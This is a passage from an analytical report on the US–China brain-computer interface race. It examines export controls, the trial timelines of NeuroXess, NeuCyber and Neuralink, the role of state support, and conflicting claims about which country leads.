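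The Entity List restricts exports and does not freeze assets. An American company needs a licence to send these institutes anything that US export rules cover, and the government is likely to refuse it. Around the same time, the Treasury separately barred Americans from trading shares in several Chinese technology companies, which may be why people often call both measures sanctions.

The notice doesn't describe the alleged weapons, and Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities* reports that the department did not elaborate. "Brain-control" could mean a weapon that a soldier steers with his brain, or one that disrupts an enemy's brain. A senior US official's mention of brain-machine interfaces at the time, reported in a press summary by the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, suggests the first meaning, while Farahany's phrase "brain-disrupting technology" suggests the second. An implant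 that only records, like those NeuroXess has demonstrated, could not disrupt an enemy's brain.

The government may have good classified evidence, but its public case consists of a single phrase that includes the word "purported." The notice does not name NeuroXess or any other well-known Chinese BCI company.

### Export controls

The United States has considered export controls on BCIs for eight years. The Commerce Department put them on a list of emerging technologies in November 2018 (Baker McKenzie, 2021). Its Bureau of Industry and Security later asked for comments on specific controls in *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021). In February 2023, officials were still weighing the possible military advantage to other countries against objections from neurotechnology advocates (Export Compliance Daily, *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI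 Tech Export Controls*, 2023). Platt reported in August 2026 that there was still no final rule.

A rule covering BCIs could be close. In June 2026 the department sent the White House an interim rule on "Critical Technologies Controls", which can take effect without another round of public comment. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) notes that the rule's description is too vague to show what it covers. Human-machine interfaces are on the government's list of critical technologies, so BCIs are a reasonable guess.

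The department already requires licences to export certain laboratory instruments to some countries, partly because data from them could help train AI for military brain-machine interfaces, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*. The effect of a BCI rule on NeuroXess would depend on how many American parts and tools the company uses, which it does not appear to have made public.

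## Judging whether state support made the difference and who is ahead

Tao told the Financial Times that official backing and eager investors had got him from the laboratory to the market sooner. Peng told TechCrunch that the Chinese industry's pace came from policy, patients, manufacturing and investment. Both may be right, but these causes are hard to separate because the leading hospitals and many of the investors are public. One way to test the state's role is to look at which steps it could have shortened and whether its help came in time.

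### The order of events

NeuroXess was founded at the end of 2021, and by September 2022 it was showing an implant at an AI conference in Shanghai. *Chinese Startup NeuroXess Releases Medical-grade Brain–computer Interface* (Lin and Wan, 2022) calls it China's first semi-invasive BCI. Nine months is very little time to design such a device from scratch, so Tao probably brought some of the technology with him from his state institute. If so, public money did speed NeuroXess up, but that money was spent years before the national BCI plan.

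Private investors seem to have paid for most of what followed. *Brain-computer interfaces in China* (Kovalev, 2026) puts NeuroXess's total fundraising at $168 million. About $98 million of that came in October 2026, so the company reached its registered trial on roughly $70 million. Its first announced movement test in a patient took place in August 2024, 11 months before the national plan.

The plan did not obviously bring a large increase in new patients either. Xu reports that Tao counted 54 exploratory cases in December 2025. By October 2026 the company's total was 65, about 11 more in ten months. The later cases probably took more work, since at least some of the patients received a complete implant to keep.

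Several other state measures came too early or too late to have helped NeuroXess by the time Tao spoke. The price categories of March 2025 matter only once a company has a product to sell. The national plan came three months before the first Triple-F operation, when the engineers must have nearly finished the device. The special review and the state-led funding round came after his interview. Tao was more likely thinking of help from Shanghai, access to a public hospital and publicly funded research.

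Dates alone can't show whether state support made the difference, because people act on support they expect. An investor in 2022 could see that the government was paying for brain research and guess that more help would follow. But the dates do count against some of the bolder claims. Beijing Review (2026), a state magazine, calls this year's national policy the "powerful fuel" of the Chinese industry, although all 32 people in NEO's registered trial had their implants before the year began. Paradromics suggests that regulators could move faster once a July 2025 plan made BCIs a national priority. By then NEO was already in the special review, its registered trial had started and the price categories existed. The plan looks more like a description of work the agencies had already begun than the cause of it.

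### Steps the state could shorten

The clearest place where state support may have made a difference is permission for the first long-term implant. A Chinese hospital can review the laboratory and animal tests itself. Kovalev adds that since May 2026 the National Health Commission only has to be notified, though it can stop a study later. The rule came too late for the first Triple-F patient, but hospitals could already approve such studies.

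Neuralink's history gives a rough idea of how much time this saves. Virgin Radio Dubai reported in 2023 that the company, founded in 2016, first asked the FDA for permission in early 2022. The FDA refused, then agreed in May 2023, about 15 months after the request. Some of that time was useful because it went into answering safety concerns, including one about the lithium battery.

Neuralink spent around six years getting to its first FDA application, while NeuroXess took less than four to put a complete system into a patient. Most of that difference can't be due to the FDA. NeuroXess started later, could learn from Neuralink's work and did not have to build a surgical robot.

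The next interval, from the first long-term patient to the trial that will support approval, offers better evidence for Tao:

| Implant | First long-term patient | Trial for approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | October 2023 | Began May 2025 | 19 months |
| Beinao-1 | Around March 2025 | First operation by early April 2026 | About 13 months |
| Triple-F | October 2025 | Began July 2026 | 9 months |
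| Neuralink | January 2024 | FDA permission November 2026 | 34 months |

According to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Neuralink announced in November that the FDA had allowed LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. Neuralink did not announce how many patients the trial would include or when it would end.

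The Chinese gap shrank with each new device, as one would expect if official support were working. It shrank even for the Triple-F, which needs more surgery than NEO. But three devices are a small sample, and each company could copy parts of its predecessor's trial while the hospitals gained experience. NeuroXess had also tested its arrays in dozens of people for short periods. Neuralink spent part of its 34 months changing its device and starting studies of speech and robotic arms, so the FDA was probably not the only reason for the wait.

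State support can shorten some steps, but it can't speed up the formation of scar tissue or the follow-up needed to observe it. A regulator can only accept a shorter follow-up, as the NMPA did with NEO.

### Patients and factories

Tao has given other explanations. He told Liu that NeuroXess's clinical progress "may surpass Musk's" because China has so many patients and its big hospitals operate so quickly. Liu also reports doctors' claim that Chinese neurosurgeons typically do more procedures in a week than some Western centres do in a year. Those Western centres could be very small, but a busy department does learn faster. The state owns these Chinese hospitals, but they were busy long before anyone wanted to make BCIs a strategic industry.

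China's medical research has sped up in other fields too. According to Science Friday's *China’s booming biotech, from a brain implant to drug discovery* (2026), China's share of newly discovered drug molecules rose from about 8 per cent a decade ago to over 40 per cent now. China also runs more clinical trials than the United States or Europe. Some of NeuroXess's speed probably comes from this general growth, which has had public support of its own.

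Of Peng's four factors, manufacturing explains the least about what has happened so far. In China Daily's *NeuroXess eyes mass BCI production with new unit coming online in H2*, Tao said the Jiangxi plant would begin operating in the second half of 2026. Its output can't have helped the company reach a trial that began on 7 July. Chinese suppliers may well have helped NeuroXess make prototypes quickly, though.

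### What comparison would show it

NeuCyber's record suggests that direct state money was not decisive. The company is state-owned, and its rotating chief executive, Li Yuan, told Laurie Chen of Reuters that it had received around 200 million yuan from the Beijing government. In March 2025 it was aiming to give Beinao-1 to 13 people by the end of the year, Reuters reported, but in March 2026 Li put the number at seven. Neuracle, which Chen describes as a private company, won approval that month.

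NeuCyber has since caught up in the number of implants. China Economic Net's *China’s Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026) reports more than 44 by October. Seven earlier patients and the 36 planned for the registered trial would make 43, so most of the increase probably came from the trial. Neuracle is an imperfect comparison because it started in 2011 and has state shareholders of its own. Still, the comparison suggests that a lot of public money is neither necessary nor sufficient for being first.

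A better test would compare BCI implants with other Chinese implants of similar risk, such as new heart devices. Researchers could measure how long each step took, in the same hospitals and at the same regulator, before and after July 2025. The plan would probably deserve some of the credit if the process became six months shorter for BCIs and only one month shorter for heart devices, but not if both sped up equally. The NMPA and the hospitals have the dates, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

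Company forecasts are a cruder check. Tao's January 2025 forecast pointed to registration by early 2028, and the later one that Liu reports points to approval in the first half of that year. In June 2025, a month before the national plan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reported that the team behind StairMed's implant also hoped for approval in 2028. Neither project has announced an earlier date since. That fits the view of a leading Chinese BCI expert, who said in Reuters' *China to Scale Up Brain-Computer Interface Devices in 3-5 Years* (2026) that "New policies will not change things overnight."

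### Washington's case that China is overtaking

People disagree about who is ahead partly because they disagree about what to count. Staff at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) count deployment, manufacturing and data, and conclude that China is becoming the leader. NEO went from its first patient to approval in 29 months, and no American company has a comparable product on sale.

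They also describe an American system that hinders its own progress. At least six federal bodies fund or regulate BCIs without shared milestones. The BRAIN Initiative, which they call the main source of government money for neurobiology, has lost about half its funding in three years, and its authorisation expires in 2027. Laboratories are short of monkeys for animal tests, and China has long been their leading source. Senator Todd Young, the commission's chair, told Bettelheim and Owens (2026, *Brain implant rivalry*) that "China is moving strategic technologies like BCI faster than the United States can."

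This is hard to dispute on deployment. The case is weaker on manufacturing, since the staff paper contains no production figures and Neuracle has sold only 13 implants. On data, China has the more ambitious plan, but preparations for its national BCI data centre began only on 5 December, and Neuralink already has more than 50,000 hours of recordings. Beinao-1's larger figure, 170,000 hours of "safe operating time", almost certainly counts time in the body rather than time in use, because spread over 44 people it comes to more than five months each at 24 hours a day.

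The staff write in the paper that new neurological treatments have a 5.9 per cent chance of FDA approval and take 11.1 years on average, but their source is a report on drug development. Drugs and implants go through different trials, so these figures are little help in estimating how long a BCI will take and do not belong in the paper. Bettelheim and Owens repeat the 11 years without mentioning that the figure is for drugs.

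NSCEB (2026) also wrote in its press release that NEO shows China can move "from approval to utilization" faster than the United States. The United States has no comparable interval, because no American company has an approved implant of this kind. The staff paper also credits China with getting the technology as far as reimbursement, although public insurance does not yet reimburse it.

### Paradromics and the technology lead

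Paradromics, a competitor of Neuracle, says China is behind on technology but more or less ahead on administration. American companies record from more electrodes, several of them inside the brain tissue, and are attempting harder tasks than closing a glove. BrainGate has been testing implants in people with FDA permission since 2009, so American researchers know far more about how electrodes age. Paradromics thinks China's real advantage is that its agencies prepare for a product before it arrives. It adds that China can now collect results from paying patients years before any American company can.

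This division is sensible, and the evidence on cursor speed and long-term speech supports the American half. But Paradromics compares a simple Chinese product that is already on sale with the most advanced American devices still in trials. StairMed's penetrating implants would be a fairer comparison. Its Mandarin speech result came out months after the Paradromics article, and if it holds up, the American lead in speech is smaller than it looked in the spring.

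### Who said "three years"?

NeuCyber is the Chinese company that said it was about three years behind. Semafor's *China ramps up brain computer interface push* (2026) mentions the admission without naming the firm. Li Yuan made it in her March interview with Chen, speaking only about the penetrating Beinao-2, whose benchmark is Neuralink. She explained that Neuralink already had more than 20 users, while Beinao-2 still had to complete animal tests and then early human studies. Chen adds that Neuralink has a robot that can insert hundreds of electrodes within minutes.

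The dates support her view. Neuralink's first patient received an implant in January 2024, and NeuCyber hopes to begin testing Beinao-2 in people by the end of 2026, according to China Daily (2026). The gap may be narrower at the next stage. Li expected the "real trial" in maybe two years. If she meant two years from March 2026, the trial would come about a year and a half after the FDA allowed LINK.

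Her estimate describes her own company's lag, not the gap between the two countries. StairMed also uses penetrating electrodes and has implanted them in 42 people, more than the "30+" Neuralink reported in November. An executive has little reason to exaggerate how far behind her company is, so her admission is more believable than most claims in this field, though a company that depends on public money can also cite a gap when asking for more.

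Tao rejects the idea that China is far behind. He told China Daily that the Americans still have an advantage in specialised chips, but that the scientific principles are much the same and China is strong in hospitals, manufacturing and putting the parts together. "A patient doesn't need a world champion in one component," he said. That is true, but his company has an interest in saying so, because its cursor record is less than half of Neuralink's.

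### The view from Europe

MERICS is more interested in whether Europe is competing at all than in whether China or the United States is ahead. It credits China with scale, citing BCI units in more than 30 Chinese hospitals and efforts by Chinese representatives to shape vocabularies and data formats at international standards bodies. Europe has good laboratories and companies such as CorTec, but MERICS analyst Altynay Junusova argues that putting safety first reduces risk and may also delay devices from reaching patients.

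An industry with about 120 long-term implant users has not yet reached scale, and MERICS itself notes that devices like NEO are some way from being commercially viable. The point about standards is stronger, because if the world adopts a Chinese data format, Chinese companies will have less to change when they export, whichever country has the best electrodes.

### Where the judgments conflict

Many of these claims can be true together, because they answer different questions:

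| Measure | Ahead in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Movement implant on sale | China |
| People with a long-term implant | Probably China |
| Cursor speed | United States |
| Long-term home use for speech | United States |
| New investment this year | Probably China |
| Public insurance for the implant | Neither |

Sources conflict on which country leads in investment. Paradromics lists venture funding among the American strengths. That was right for 2025, when Neuralink's $600 million round alone was nearly three times the $212 million that the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives for all Chinese BCI start-ups. It looks out of date for 2026. Kovalev cites about $1.08 billion for Chinese companies in the first half of the year and $932 million for American ones up to mid-November. The lower Chinese estimate, $890 million, also covers only six months. But the Chinese total includes a lot of money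 for headsets, so American implant companies may still be better funded.

A deeper disagreement is over how slow American trials are. The commission's staff see this as a bottleneck, and want a single ethics review for studies at several hospitals and fewer FDA holds on early trials. Paradromics counts "more rigorous clinical trial programs" as part of the American lead. Both could be right about different delays. Following patients for a year instead of five months produces more evidence about an implant, but sending the same plan to ten ethics committees does not. The commission says it wants to keep the FDA's standards, but China gained much of its speed with NEO by accepting a small trial and a short follow-up, and any country trying to match that speed will come under pressure to do the same.

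### A race to do what?

Luo Minmin, who directs the Chinese Institute for Brain Research and is NeuCyber's chief scientist, said of the technology at a conference in Beijing on 21 November, "Now that we can do it, the question is: so what?" According to China Economic Net, he thinks people with high-level paralysis may care less about using a computer mouse than about controlling basic bodily functions, or standing and walking again. He wants companies to show that an implant can do things that voice commands and eye-tracking can't.

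Most of the figures used to judge who is ahead don't show that an implant works better than a simpler alternative. Someone with a neck injury can usually speak, so a faster cursor matters only if it works better than voice control. NEO's trial did not compare the implant with a simple switch controlling the same glove. Speech implants come closest to showing an advantage, because a person with advanced ALS may be unable to give voice commands, and eye-tracking is slow and tiring.

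The race is also less national than it sounds. Tao trained in Boston, and Kovalev writes that Bashar Badran, who runs clinical work and science at Gestala, used to work at Neuralink. American researchers have relied on Chinese monkeys. Rivalry may help patients if it brings in money and leads insurers to decide sooner, but it also rewards companies for results that are easy to count. In October, Luo's own institute reported how many people had Beinao-1 and for how many hours, but it has not yet published how many of them can now do something they could not do with a cheaper device.
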